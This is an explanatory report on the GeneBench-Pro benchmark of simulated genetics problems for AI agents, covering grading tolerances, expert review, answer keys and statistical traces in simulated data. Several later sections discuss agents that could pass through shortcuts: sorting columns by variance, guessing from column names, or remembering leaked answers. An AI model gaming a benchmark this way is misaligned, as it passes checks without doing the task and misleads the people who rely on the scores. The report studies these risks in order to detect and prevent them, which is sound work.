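The screening problem from the start of this report is one of the ten public case studies. It concerns a disease caused by faults in an invented gene, DRX1. A carrier has one faulty copy, and when both parents are carriers, each child has a one in four chance of having the disease.

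The task is to find five probabilities. The first two are the shares of carriers among screened adults of African and of European ancestry. The third is the probability that an adult of African ancestry is a carrier despite a negative test. The fourth is the share of carriers in the whole roster of possible partners. The fifth is the risk of an affected child when an adult of African ancestry who tested negative has a partner from that roster. The prompt names the five files and gives the one-in-four chance that a child of two carriers is affected, but it contains almost nothing else about the method.

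The agent first has to decide who is a carrier, because the files contain raw readings instead of diagnoses. One fault is a deletion of part of the gene, which shows up as a drop in the amount of DNA measured there. A similar stretch of DNA elsewhere in the genome can produce a signal that looks like the deletion, so the agent has to tell the two apart. Some people also have two genetic markers that come from a shared ancestor, which the agent should count as one fault if they are on the same copy of the gene and separately if they are on opposite copies.

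The agent then has to estimate how often the test misses a carrier. The calibration file contains people whose true status is known, and it shows that the test is worse at finding the deletion in people of African ancestry. Suppose, using invented figures, that 120 out of 1,000 people in this group are carriers, and that the test finds 70% of them and never gives a false positive. It misses 36 carriers, so 916 people test negative and 3.9% of them are carriers. If the agent pooled all ancestries and concluded that the test finds 90% of carriers, it would expect only 12 missed carriers among 892 negative results, or 1.3%, and would tell these patients that their risk is a third of its true value.

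In the last stage, the agent works out the share of carriers among the possible partners. Only some partners have test results, and those who do are not typical of the whole group, like the clinic attendees in the cholesterol problem. The agent therefore has to adjust the results to match the make-up of the full roster.

Li and Ho give 0.0396 as the correct probability that a person of African ancestry is a carrier despite a negative test. Multiplying this by the probability that the partner is a carrier and by one quarter gives the couple's risk, 0.00277, so about 28% of the partner roster must be carriers. That share would be very high for a serious recessive disease in a real population, so an agent that checked its result against general medical knowledge might wrongly suspect a mistake.

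An error at any stage carries through to the final answer. In the invented example, pooling the ancestries would also cut the couple's estimated risk by two thirds, even if the agent made no other mistakes.

### Trials, reviewers and repairs

Once a draft problem has passed the author's checks, frontier models attempt it. The researchers read the records of these attempts for leaked information, unintended routes to the answer and mismatches between the prompt and the grader. They then revise the problem and repeat the process. OpenAI used its own GPT models to make the problems harder, and acknowledges that it suspected this might bias the benchmark against those models. Li and Ho also used AI systems to help design and review the problems.

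Eleven outside experts, from graduate students to professors, reviewed 84 candidate problems. They received the prompt, the data, a full report on the design, and the results of the author's checks. Two problems had fatal flaws and were withdrawn, leaving 82 reviewed problems in the benchmark.

Some reviewers objected that questions were unclear. The original prompt for the cancer drug problem didn't make clear that the question covered only tumours in which a structural variant (SV) had activated the drug's target, so an agent could reasonably have included tumours that merely had many copies of the target gene. Li and Ho added "SV-driven" to the prompt. In a problem about estimating ancestry, a reviewer pointed out a defensible method that the grader would have rejected, and Li and Ho changed the grader to accept it.

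Other objections were about mistakes in the simulation or the answer key. One problem asked for the genetic correlation between two traits using LD score regression, a standard method. A reviewer found that the reference analysis didn't implement the method properly, partly because it used ordinary regression instead of weighted regression, so an agent that applied the method correctly could have failed. In another problem, a reviewer noticed that a simulated correlation between parents and children was too low, at 0.38, and traced this to a faulty formula in the simulator.

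An answer key from a simulation can be wrong because of an expert's mistake, just like one from a published paper. The mistake is easier to find and repair in a simulation, because a reviewer with access to the simulator can compare its output with what the equations should produce.

The reviewers saw the intended solution, so their approval shows only that they found it defensible once somebody had explained it, not that an expert with just the prompt and the files would arrive at the same answer. Testing that with one expert attempt at every problem would take more than 2,500 hours, at 20 hours per problem. OpenAI reports that reviewers estimated 20 to 40 hours of expert work for a typical problem, while Li and Ho put it at 10 to 40. The other 47 problems in the benchmark had no external review. If fatal flaws are as common among them as among the 84 candidates, about one of the 47 has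 one, and more may have lesser faults.

### From 103 problems to 129

GeneBench had 103 problems. For GeneBench-Pro, Li and Ho withdrew three because of fatal issues, substantially redesigned 54 of the remaining 100 and added 29 new ones, for a total of 129. The redesigns were partly meant to make the problems harder, so the 54 originals weren't necessarily faulty. Because of the redesigns, a model's scores on the two benchmarks can't be compared directly.

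OpenAI has published ten of the 129 problems in full, with the data, the grader and a report that explains the simulation and the solution. It gave another 50, selected to favour relatively difficult problems, to Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models. It keeps the other 69 private. Keeping problems private makes future models less likely to train on the answers, but the public can check only 8% of the benchmark. The ten published problems are probably better than average, because OpenAI chose them from those that outside experts had reviewed.

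## How can a grader accept every sound analysis and reject the unsound ones?

GeneBench-Pro's script passes a number if it falls within a tolerance band, a fixed range around the answer key. To accept every defensible analysis and reject every plausible wrong one, the tolerance must be at least as large as the distance from the key to the farthest defensible answer and smaller than the distance to the nearest plausible wrong answer. If a wrong answer lies closer to the key than a defensible one does, no tolerance meets both conditions, and the author has to change the data or the question.

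In the four-variable salt model, the true effect of salt (X) on blood pressure (Y) is 1, and the correct analysis regresses Y on X and age (Z). The noise in Y and the part of X that Z doesn't explain both have variance 1, so the standard error with n rows of data is about 1/√n, or 0.05 with 400 rows. An acceptance band of 1 ± 0.2 then extends four standard errors in each direction, and a correct analysis falls outside it about once in 16,000 samples. Leaving out age gives an estimate near 2, and adding urinary protein gives one near 0. Each has a standard error of about 0.06, so neither has a realistic chance of passing.

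With only 25 rows, the standard error of the correct analysis rises to 0.2, and its estimate falls outside the same band about a third of the time. The two wrong analyses still fail more than 99% of the time, so the small sample mostly penalizes agents that did the analysis correctly. Widening the band to ±0.43 would pass 95% of correct analyses. This would do little harm here, because the mistakes move the answer by a whole unit, but it would let through mistakes that moved the answer by 0.4.

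More data doesn't help if a mistake barely changes the answer. For example, age might have so weak an effect that ignoring it gives 1.05. OpenAI describes such problems as too numerically insensitive. Narrowing the band to ±0.04 would exclude 1.05 but also fail 42% of correct analyses of 400 rows, so it is better to simulate a stronger effect of age.

### Grading the estimate instead of the truth

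Li and Ho deal with sampling error by using the correct regression's estimate on the given file as the key, instead of the true effect. Suppose the true effect is 1, but the correct regression on a particular 25-row file returns 1.27. If the key is 1.27, an agent that runs this regression matches it exactly, however unlucky the sample. The band then only has to cover differences between sound methods applied to the same rows, which are usually smaller than differences between samples. For example, an analyst who drops a random tenth of the rows typically moves the estimate by a third of a standard error, or about 0.07. This analyst's estimate would nearly always fall within a band of ±0.2 around 1.27.

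The key for the cholesterol problem is the reference analysis's estimate, 9.96, rather than the simulated value, 10.8. Li and Ho report three variations on that analysis that they consider acceptable, with estimates of 9.86, 10.20 and 10.27. If the key were 10.8 with the same tolerance, all four analyses would fail, and a sound, unbiased analysis of a newly simulated cohort would pass only about three times in ten.

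Simulating roughly a hundred times as many people would reduce the sampling error enough to make 10.8 a usable answer key. But real studies are often small, and an analyst has to be able to handle them.

The author can also fail to follow the rule. For a problem about patients' response to a drug over time, an outside reviewer recommended basing the answer key on the realised data and noted that the prompt allowed several defensible ways to model toxicity and a biomarker. Li and Ho changed the key and specified the modelling choices in the prompt. Before those changes, an agent could have failed the problem with a sound analysis, even though the problem had passed the author's checks.

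### What the ablations test

An ablation reruns the reference analysis with one step left out or done wrongly. The author uses ablations to check that plausible mistakes fail, and runs harmless variations to check that they pass. Li and Ho publish the results of 15 analyses of the cholesterol problem. Four pass and eleven fail. The table shows ten of the 15, graded with tolerances of 0.40 for the effect and 1.00 for the average.

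| Analysis | Effect | Average LDL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference analysis | 9.96 | 123.09 | pass |
| Calibrates without self-reported statin use | 9.86 | 123.36 | pass |
| Calibrates without age, sex and BMI | 10.27 | 123.36 | pass |
| Calibrates with only the lab reading, capillary reading and refill record | 10.20 | 123.69 | pass |
| Calibrates without the refill record | 9.28 | 122.84 | fail |
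| Doesn't reweight the attendees | 8.28 | 129.65 | fail |
| Uses the raw lab readings, without reweighting | 4.56 | 110.48 | fail |
| Adds 30 points for people who report taking statins, without reweighting | 4.77 | 123.12 | fail |
| Uses the attendees' capillary readings, without reweighting | 10.84 | 131.99 | fail |
| Leaves age, sex, BMI and ancestry out of the final regression | 10.63 | 123.09 | fail |

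The largest error in the effect is 0.32 among the passing analyses, and the smallest is 0.67 among the failing ones. Any tolerance between these two values would give the same 15 results, so the choice of 0.40 isn't critical for the analyses that Li and Ho tried.

This grader relies mostly on the effect to reject unsound analyses. All eleven failing analyses name the right variant, so they would all pass if the question asked only for the variant. If it asked for the variant and the average, four would still pass. One of these four adds a flat 30 points for people who report taking statins and doesn't account for who came to the clinic. Its average is off by only 0.02 because these two errors nearly cancel, but its effect is less than half the correct value.

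Skipping the checks on the genetic data changes which variant an agent picks. With no checks, it picks the damaged column 18, which has the strongest association, at 13.23 points per copy. If it removes columns with too many missing readings but doesn't test for Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, it picks column 19, at 9.30.

A rejection is fair only if the files also contain evidence against the rejected analysis, as they do for the analysis that omits the refill record. In the audit file, untreated LDL exceeds the lab reading by an average of 0.12 points among the third of patients with the lowest refill values, 17.52 in the middle third and 37.31 in the highest third. An agent that looks at these differences can see that it needs the refill record and that a flat correction for statins would not be enough.

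GeneBench-Pro's tolerances are absolute distances from the answer key, so each quantity needs its own. In the carrier-screening problem, a tolerance of 0.001 would be 2.5% of the key for the risk of being a carrier despite a negative test (0.0396). It would be 36% of the key for the couple's risk of an affected child (0.00277), which is loose enough to accept some serious mistakes.

### Cutoffs that shouldn't matter

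Competent analysts often use different cutoffs to clean the same data. In the salt example, one might discard patients whose blood pressure is more than 2 standard deviations from the average, while another uses 1.5. Discarding patients by their outcome makes the estimated effect slightly too small, and in a large sample the two analysts would get 0.97 and 0.93. A grader that accepts 1 ± 0.2 would pass both, but one that accepts only 1 ± 0.05 would fail the second analyst just because of the cutoff.

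Li and Ho require nearby reasonable cutoffs to lead to the same grade. In the cholesterol problem, column 18 has readings for 85% of attendees, and every other column has them for at least 95%, so an agent can require 90% or 95% and remove the same column. The reference analysis also caps the most extreme attendance weights, but Li and Ho found that skipping this step leaves the answer within tolerance. The Hardy–Weinberg test is much more sensitive to the choice of cutoff, because column 19 only narrowly fails the usual one. Since the data are simulated, the author can easily fix this by damaging the column more.

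### Preferences the ablations missed

OpenAI is confident that a pass doesn't depend on the author's preferences, largely because of these checks. They remove many arbitrary choices, but the cholesterol problem suggests that some remain.

The analysis in the last row of the table, for example, differs from the reference analysis only in leaving age, sex, BMI and ancestry out of the final regression. In Li and Ho's equations, variant 42 is independent of all of these, so leaving them out makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The result, 10.63, is closer to the simulated effect than the key is, but it fails. Geneticists routinely adjust for ancestry, so Li and Ho could reasonably call the omission careless. But the prompt doesn't mention covariates, and an agent could have checked variant 42 against ancestry and seen little need to adjust.

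Ablations also can't cover an analysis that nobody thought to try. According to the equations, a capillary reading is a person's untreated LDL plus random error, and all 520 invited people have a reading. An agent could regress these readings on the variant. It wouldn't need to correct for statins, because they don't affect the readings, or reweight the sample, because nobody is missing. Random error in the outcome makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, so on average this analysis gives the true effect. An agent can't see the equations, but it could use the audit file to check that capillary readings track untreated LDL whether or not the patient takes statins.

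The high average of 131.99 in the table implies that Li and Ho's ablations use only the attendees' capillary readings. Li and Ho don't report a result for all 520 readings. An analysis that used them all might pass, but its estimate would tend towards 10.8 instead of 9.96, so it could easily miss the band. Li and Ho also list the use of "proxy LDL" as a common failure among agents. If any of those agents used all 520 readings, they may have failed with a sound analysis.

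The reference analysis is open to criticism because it replaces each attendee's LDL with a prediction that doesn't use the person's genotype. If the prediction is imperfect, it misses part of the difference that the variant makes, so the estimated effect tends to be too small. In one extreme ablation, the prediction uses only the lab reading and demographics, which explain 27% of the variation in the audit file, and the estimated effect is 1.66. The full model explains 85%, so it should lose much less of the effect, but it probably still loses some. An analyst could avoid the loss by including the variant in the prediction model, but Li and Ho report no result for this either.

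The problem still has some use. GPT-5.5 passed it in 42.4% of runs, so an agent can work out the intended analysis from the files. Li and Ho may also have revised it for GeneBench-Pro. But their claim that each problem has a single defensible answer is a judgement. The ablations can't prove it, because they can only show that the wrong analyses the author tried give different answers.

### Preferences in the question

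The author also chooses the estimand. In the carrier-screening problem, OpenAI's case study standardises the couple's risk to the whole roster of partners, as if people paired at random. People often choose partners of similar ancestry, so if carrier rates differ between ancestries, a typical couple's risk would differ from the answer key. The prompt states the choice, so the grading is fair to agents, but a clinic might want a different number.

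In another public problem, the agent must decide whether to pursue a drug target. It estimates how much more slowly cells grow when researchers silence a particular piece of RNA, after separating out the effect of a neighbouring gene. In the prompt OpenAI published, the agent should recommend the target only if silencing it changes growth by −0.08 or less on a log scale, which means at least 5% fewer cells after ten days. Silencing the neighbouring gene must also reduce the number of cells by less than about 16%. These cutoffs, like the weight on toxicity in the cancer drug problem, are the author's choice.

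Even a stated cutoff can make grading unfair if the key is close to it. Suppose the key were −0.085 with a tolerance of 0.02. An agent that estimated −0.075 would be within the tolerance but would recommend against the target and fail, because recommendations must match exactly. The author must therefore keep the key farther from the cutoff than the tolerance.

Some choices are only about labels. One problem compared a gene's activity on a person's two copies of a chromosome. A reviewer objected that the sign of the answer depended on the arbitrary choice of which copy came first, and Li and Ho redesigned the prompt and data. A public problem about ancestry avoids this ambiguity by telling the agent to label the parent with the smaller share of ancestry A "parent1".

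### Preferences in the wording

Cyrillus Tan, a researcher at the New York Genome Center who reviewed some of the problems, told OpenAI, "Different prompt wording or task specification can greatly affect which analyses appear permissible." One public prompt shows why this could matter. Apart from the standard instructions, it is a single sentence that asks for a genetic variant's effect on a gene's activity in "activated" monocytes, a type of white blood cell, without defining "activated". The omission is fair if the corrected data separate activated cells from resting ones so clearly that any sensible cutoff selects much the same cells. Otherwise, the grade depends on which cutoff the problem's author chose.

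A prompt about ancient DNA tells the agent to assume an instrument error of about 1%, but the data file lists an error rate of 16% for the first samples. The prompt explains that the 16% is the average of the error rates in two directions. Presumably, the instrument causes 1% error in both directions and damage to the old DNA raises the rate in only one, so the rates are 1% and 31%. A careful agent could work this out. Another might read "assume" as an instruction to use 1% throughout, and it would fail partly because it followed the prompt as it understood it.

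The author can reduce such misreadings by adding detail, but detail can give away the method. In a problem that used genetic variants to estimate the effects of proteins on a disease, a reviewer found that the answer key depended on "a particular pipeline not uniquely dictated by the prompt", and that other reasonable, standard approaches might have given different answers. Li and Ho responded by specifying the exact quantity in the prompt, including how to prune the variants. In another problem, two kinds of DNA sequencing gave contradictory evidence, and they told agents to use only one kind. Agents then didn't have to guess what the author wanted, but the problem no longer tested how they would handle the conflict.

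It isn't clear how consistently such fixes reach the agents. One of the ten public problems looks like the protein problem, since it concerns two neighbouring proteins and the same statistical difficulties. Its published prompt asks for the direct effect of each protein but doesn't mention pruning. Either this is a different problem or the fix was less explicit than Li and Ho's description suggests.

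### How far the safeguards go

Outside review is the best answer to these worries, since reviewers caught several author preferences that the ablations and trial runs had missed. But reviewers who have seen the intended solution can easily overlook an equally good alternative, and 47 of the problems had no outside review.

Li and Ho's rule that the solution must use established methods doesn't settle the matter either, because a problem can have more than one established method. The literature supports both weighting attendees to represent everyone invited and using a measurement that everyone already has.

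Li and Ho have also withdrawn faulty problems, but it is harder to estimate how many they haven't found, partly because an unfair problem and a very hard one can produce the same score. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on 45.7% of the problems, with about ten attempts at each. A problem's prompt and files probably lead to the answer in the key if agents that haven't seen the key repeatedly reach that answer. But when an agent always fails, someone has to read its work to find out whether it made a mistake or a reasonable choice that the grader doesn't accept.

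For the ten public problems, any statistician can now check whether the published grader rejects sound analyses by running an alternative they consider sound and submitting the result. If the grader rejects the result, the problem's author either missed a defensible analysis or needs to explain what in the files rules it out.

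## Can statistical traces of the simulator give the answer away?

An ablation shows whether a plausible mistake would pass, but not whether an answer could pass without causal reasoning. Simulated data often contain regularities that reveal which variables come first in the causal order, and an agent that relied on them could choose the right analysis without understanding the problem.

In the four-variable salt model, age (Z) has variance 1, salt intake (X) has 2, blood pressure (Y) has 11 and urinary protein (C) has 22. The variances rise along the causal order because each variable combines the variation from its causes with its own noise. An agent that sorted the columns by variance would recover the causal order even if the columns had no names.

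The agent can answer the question from the order alone. If it regresses blood pressure on every column with a smaller variance, it includes age and salt, leaves out protein, and gets the correct effect of 1. It has then told the confounder (age) from the collider (protein) without the outside knowledge this should take.

The rule fails when the units change. If the laboratory records protein in a unit ten times as large, the variance of C drops from 22 to 0.22 and protein moves to the front of the order. The same rule now adjusts for protein and gives an effect of 0, even though the patients are the same.

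### Sort, then regress

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that this pattern is widespread in the simulated data used to test causal discovery algorithms. These algorithms take a table of data and infer which variables cause which. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops.

They measure the pattern with varsortability, the share of directed paths in the graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A tie counts as half, and paths of the same length between the same two variables count once. A value of 1 means sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means the variances don't help to find the order. In the salt model, all nine paths lead to higher variance, so varsortability is 1. With protein in the larger unit, only four of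 the nine do, and varsortability falls to 0.44.

Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately naive algorithm, sortnregress, to find out how much of a benchmark can be solved using this pattern. It sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on all the variables before it using the lasso, which sets weak coefficients to zero. Each remaining coefficient becomes an arrow. With enough data, this recovers the salt model's whole graph with every coefficient correct.

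Their tests used random graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with 1,000 rows of data each. Following common practice, they drew the size of each direct effect at random between 0.5 and 2, with either sign. Two-thirds of such effects are larger than 1 in size. A variable must vary more than its cause if the effect is larger than 1 and the two have no other connection. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in every setting.

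On these data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms that had seemed surprisingly good at finding the true graph. The researchers then standardised the data, shifting and rescaling every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. NOTEARS did far worse, as did the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise in all variables. Sortnregress did no better than a random order, because it sorts variables by variance and all the variances were now equal.

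A two-variable case suggests why NOTEARS is so sensitive to scale. NOTEARS looks for the graph with the smallest total squared error. If age causes salt intake, the error is age's variance of 1 plus the variance of 1 that age leaves unexplained in salt intake, for a total of 2. If salt intake causes age, the error is salt intake's variance of 2 plus the variance of ½ that it leaves unexplained in age, for a total of 2½. NOTEARS therefore picks the first graph, which is the true one. After standardisation, both graphs have an error of 1½, so the algorithm can't use the error to choose between them. In larger graphs, its behaviour also depends on how it searches, and the 2021 paper's account of that is partly conjecture.

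The pattern had already affected Causality 4 Climate, a competition at the 2019 NeurIPS machine learning conference. Ordinary regression on the raw data outperformed causal discovery algorithms there, because the size of a regression coefficient was informative about whether a causal link existed.

Nonlinear simulations can have the same weakness. Reisach and colleagues sorted the variables of some nonlinear datasets by variance and drew an arrow from each variable to every later one. This gave 60% to 91% fewer variable pairs with a wrongly predicted intervention effect than a random order did, depending on the type of graph.

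Real data may lack such traces. In the same study, a widely used set of protein measurements from human cells, whose causal graph biologists agree on, had a varsortability of only 0.57. On these data, neither the algorithms nor the sorting rule consistently outperformed the other.

### Why rescaling is not enough

Standardising every column is easy and makes all the variances equal. But it doesn't change the correlations, which also contain information about the causal order.

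R² is the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain in a regression. In a linear model where every noise term has variance 1, a variable's unexplained variance is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of its squared direct effects on other variables). Age affects salt by 1 and blood pressure by 2, so its unexplained variance is 1/(1 + 1 + 4) = 1/6. For salt, blood pressure and protein, it is 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The total variances of age, salt, blood pressure and protein are 1, 2, 11 and 22, so the unexplained shares are 1/6, 1/6, 1/22 and 1/22, and the R² values are 0.833, 0.833, 0.955 and 0.955.

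Changing the units doesn't affect these values. They separate the two early variables, age and salt, from the two late ones, blood pressure and protein, but they don't separate the variables within each pair.

The partial order is still useful to an agent that doesn't reason about causes. Suppose the agent puts the four columns in some order, regresses blood pressure on every column placed before it, and reports the coefficient on salt. It gets the right answer only if the earlier columns are exactly age and salt. This is true of 2 of the 24 possible orders, so a random order works 8% of the time. Sorting by R² puts age and salt first, but blood pressure and protein are tied, so sampling noise determines which comes next. The agent therefore gets the right answer about half the time.

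In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023), Reisach, Tami and colleagues turned this into a second naive algorithm, which sorts by R² instead of variance. They also defined R²-sortability by analogy with varsortability. The salt model has an R²-sortability of 0.89.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,000 simulated graphs with 20 variables each, after standardising the data. Half were Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every possible link is equally likely, and half were scale-free graphs, in which a few variables have many links. They compared it with two established algorithms, PC, which infers arrows from patterns of statistical independence, and FGES, which searches for the best-fitting graph. When PC or FGES left a link undirected, the researchers assumed the right direction, which favoured those two algorithms. On the scale-free graphs, sorting by R² beat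 both except at the lowest levels of R²-sortability. On the Erdős–Rényi graphs, it beat PC and matched or exceeded FGES only when R²-sortability was close to 1.

R² tends to rise along the causal order because the simulator draws every noise term from the same distribution while the inherited variation keeps growing. Late in a long chain, noise is a tiny part of the total variation. Reisach and colleagues proved that R² approaches 1 along a chain if the logarithm of the effect size is positive on average. The usual effects between 0.5 and 2 meet this condition, since their average logarithm is about 0.16. Standardised data from such a simulator can therefore contain relationships that are almost free of noise, unlike most real measurements.

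It is unknown how often real data have this pattern. The protein data have an R²-sortability of 0.82, but the R² algorithm still did poorly on resampled versions of them. It wrongly predicted the intervention effects for an average of 48 pairs of proteins. PC also did poorly, with an average of 44, and a graph with no arrows averaged 53. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) found that R²-sortability fell sharply when the simulator switched from linear relationships with normally distributed noise to nonlinear ones with other noise. Both kinds of sortability were also low on graphs from bnlearn, a software package with networks modelled on real applications.

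### Repairing the simulator

If rescaling the finished table comes too late, the simulator can standardise each variable before using it to generate later ones, as *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) proposed. Every variable's causes are then on the same scale, however late it is generated.

If each variable in a chain equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, an ordinary simulation gives correlations between neighbours of 0.71, 0.82, 0.87 and so on. An analyst can infer the direction of the chain from this rise, even after standardising the table. With the repair, the correlations are all 0.71.

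Applied to the salt model, the repair gives these values:

| Variable | Variance, ordinary simulation | R², ordinary simulation | R², repaired simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z (age) | 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| X (salt intake) | 2 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Y (blood pressure) | 11 | 0.955 | 0.898 |
| C (urinary protein) | 22 | 0.955 | 0.784 |

Sorting the variables by the last column gives the order salt, protein, age, blood pressure. R²-sortability falls from 0.89 to 0.56. An agent that followed the sorting rule would now adjust for protein and get the wrong answer.

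The repair also changes the correct answer. Raising salt by one standard deviation raises blood pressure by 0.43 standard deviations in the ordinary simulation but by 0.34 in the repaired one, because the repaired simulator shrinks the salt values before passing them on. The repair creates a different model, so an author who adopts it has to compute a new answer key.

Ormaniec and colleagues proved two results that explain why the repair works. The first is that the share of a variable's variance explained by its causes has an upper limit below 100%. For example, the share is at most 94% when each variable has no more than two causes, effects are no larger than 2 and the noise has variance 1. The second result applies to graphs in which no more than one route connects any two variables. In ordinary standardised data from such a graph, someone who knows only that all direct effects are larger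 than 1 can work out the direction of nearly every arrow that the independence patterns leave ambiguous. In repaired data with normally distributed noise, knowing the sizes of the effects isn't enough to work out the direction of any of these arrows. The proof doesn't extend to graphs with several routes between two variables, such as the salt model.

*Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) reports that R²-sortability stayed near 0.5 for the commonly used sparse graphs, and sorting by R² lost its advantage. Denser graphs showed a mild reversed pattern, with R² tending to fall along the causal order. Some other proposed repairs did worse. One, which makes noise half of the variance of every variable that has causes, produced a reversed R² pattern as strong as the original one. Another produced variances that fall along the causal order.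 A reversed pattern is no safer, because an agent can sort the other way.

### Is the pattern always an artefact?

Herman and colleagues argue that variance rising along the causal order can't be a property of nature, because it depends on which variable the modeller starts with. In a chain of three variables with equal noise, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. If a scientist leaves out the first variable, the chain begins with a variance of 2, although the physical system is the same. Any variable in a real dataset has causes that nobody measured, so its place in the table's causal order shouldn't help predict its variance.

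This is a good argument against expecting the pattern in general, but particular systems might still have it. A river gathers water as it flows, so its flow could plausibly vary more downstream. Lohse and Wahl measured sortability in a river dataset and in data from a physical test rig with known causes, and found the two at opposite extremes. Herman and colleagues take this as evidence that the consistent pattern in simulations is unrealistic. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that sortability may be a genuine property of some real data. Both readings are fair. For a benchmark, it matters most that an agent can't know in advance which kind of system it has.

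Weichwald co-wrote the 2021 paper that identified the variance pattern, but he and his co-authors now question the effort to remove every such pattern. They write that "eliminating one artifact installs another". Ormaniec and colleagues' fix, for example, restricts the simulated effects to a narrower range, which makes some real dependencies so weak that algorithms can miss them.

They also found a trace unrelated to variance or R². They compared FLOP, which finds only the arrows implied by correlations and guesses the rest, with DirectLiNGAM, which can in theory find every arrow if the noise is not normally distributed. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with non-normal noise, FLOP did better, even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. Correlations leave few arrows ambiguous in these graphs, so FLOP seldom had to guess. DirectLiNGAM did better on simple chains, where correlations leave every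 direction open, so the ranking depended on which graphs were simulated.

Kugler and colleagues conjecture that no benchmark can be free of such effects. They recommend that authors treat each choice in the simulator as an assumption, state it openly, and vary it to see when a method stops working. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for generators that sample widely from an explicitly defined range of models. These recommendations make sense for research on algorithms, where a reader wants to know which method suits which data. An agent benchmark usually reports one score, so its author has more reason to remove a known shortcut than to document it.

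### Do AI agents use these traces?

All of these findings concern causal discovery algorithms. No published study appears to have tested whether language-model agents use variance or R² to find a causal order. In the closest work, researchers give language models raw numbers and ask for the causes. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025), GPT-3.5 succeeded only on the simplest datasets. This result is weak evidence about current agents, which can write one line of code to compute a column's variance.

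Training is one way an agent could learn to exploit such traces. AVICI, a neural network that predicts causal graphs, learned from simulated data. Ormaniec and colleagues found that its accuracy, like that of sorting by R², fell when they removed the trace, and they suggest that it may be exploiting the correlations in its training data. Removing the trace also made the data unlike anything AVICI had trained on, which could explain some of the drop. A language model rewarded for correct answers on thousands of datasets from one simulator might similarly learn to exploit that simulator's traces.

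To try to prevent this, *FoundCause* (2026), which also trains a network on simulated data, randomly rescales the variables and adds measurement noise, rounding and other distortions. It applies these to causes and effects alike, so that a distortion by itself doesn't reveal the causal direction. Random rescaling hides the variances but can't change R², so any protection against the R² trace has to come from the other distortions.

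An agent could also take the shortcut unknowingly, by running an algorithm that depends on it. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) proposes that agents help with data inspection and interpretation but leave the causal arrows to formal algorithms and human experts. This would stop agents from inventing causes. But if an agent ran NOTEARS on raw simulated data, it could get the right graph because of the variances, and a reader of its log would see only a reasonable choice of a well-known method.

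The risk is probably low for problems like the one about LDL cholesterol in GeneBench. The problem's author wrote the equations by hand, in real units such as years and milligrams per decilitre, so the variances mostly reflect the units. Knowing the causal order also wouldn't tell an agent how much statins had lowered each reading. Checking is more important for benchmarks that sample many causal models automatically, like that of Leban and colleagues, especially if all effects and noise terms are drawn from the same distributions. Meaningful column names complicate the matter because an agent may infer the order from them without needing the variances.

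Researchers could test agents directly by giving them the same data twice, with some columns in different units the second time. An agent that had worked out the causal structure should estimate the same effect both times, once the units are converted to match. One that sorted the columns by variance would often choose different control variables and estimate a different effect.

### Checking a dataset before release

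A benchmark's author can run these trivial baselines on every generated dataset without waiting for such experiments, because sorting and regressing takes seconds. The grader can then score the baselines' answers as if an agent had submitted them. For a question about an effect size, the baseline regresses the outcome on every column earlier in the order and reports the coefficient on the treatment. The author should sort by variance and by R², in both directions, and include a random order for comparison.

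The random order matters because a trivial rule will sometimes be right by luck. In the salt model, a random order passes 8% of the time. If sorting by variance passes on 10% of a large set of similar problems, the variances reveal little about the answer. If it passes on 90%, an agent's high score is weak evidence of causal reasoning, even if the agent never looked at a variance.

It is better to change the simulator until a baseline does about as well as chance than to delete every dataset on which the baseline passes. Deletion would leave only datasets in which the variances suggest the wrong causal order, and an agent could learn to avoid whatever order they suggest.

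*Composable Causality* (2026), a toolkit that generates time-series benchmarks, produced raw data with an average varsortability of 0.93 for effects that occur within a single time step. Sortnregress achieved an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means that an algorithm found every true arrow and no false ones. DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series, achieved 0.99, which would have looked like strong evidence of causal discovery without the sortnregress baseline. In one setting, the F1 score fell from 1.00 on the raw data to 0.44 after standardisation.

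The damage was limited because the shortcut applied to only one to three of the four to eight arrows in each graph. Scores on standardised data remained well above chance. The toolkit now offers a standardised version of its data, records the varsortability of every dataset it generates, and includes the check in its default baselines. Readers can compare any algorithm's score with the score from sorting alone.

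These baselines detect only traces that someone has already thought of. Researchers had used simulated graphs for years before the 2021 paper, and the R² criterion came two years after it. Even if every known baseline fails, an agent trained on enough data from the same simulator might still find a rule that works.

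## Can an agent score from names, memory or leaked answers?

Sorting columns by variance at least requires an agent to look at the numbers, but sometimes it can answer without them. If the salt question asked only whether salt raises or lowers blood pressure, any language model could answer "raises" without opening the file. Asking for the size of the effect on an arbitrary scale prevents this, but the column names still help the agent choose its control variables. An agent might also remember the answer from its training data, or find it in a file the benchmark's author forgot to clean.

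### Names

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, simulated the health of people who consume a certain drink, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. The drink improves health in one version of the data and harms it in another. They showed models each version under two brand names, "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar". The name has no effect in the simulation, so a model should reach the same conclusion from the same data under either name.

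| Name of the drink | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | beneficial | harmful | harmful | beneficial |
| HealthPlus | harmful | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | harmful | harmful | harmful | beneficial |

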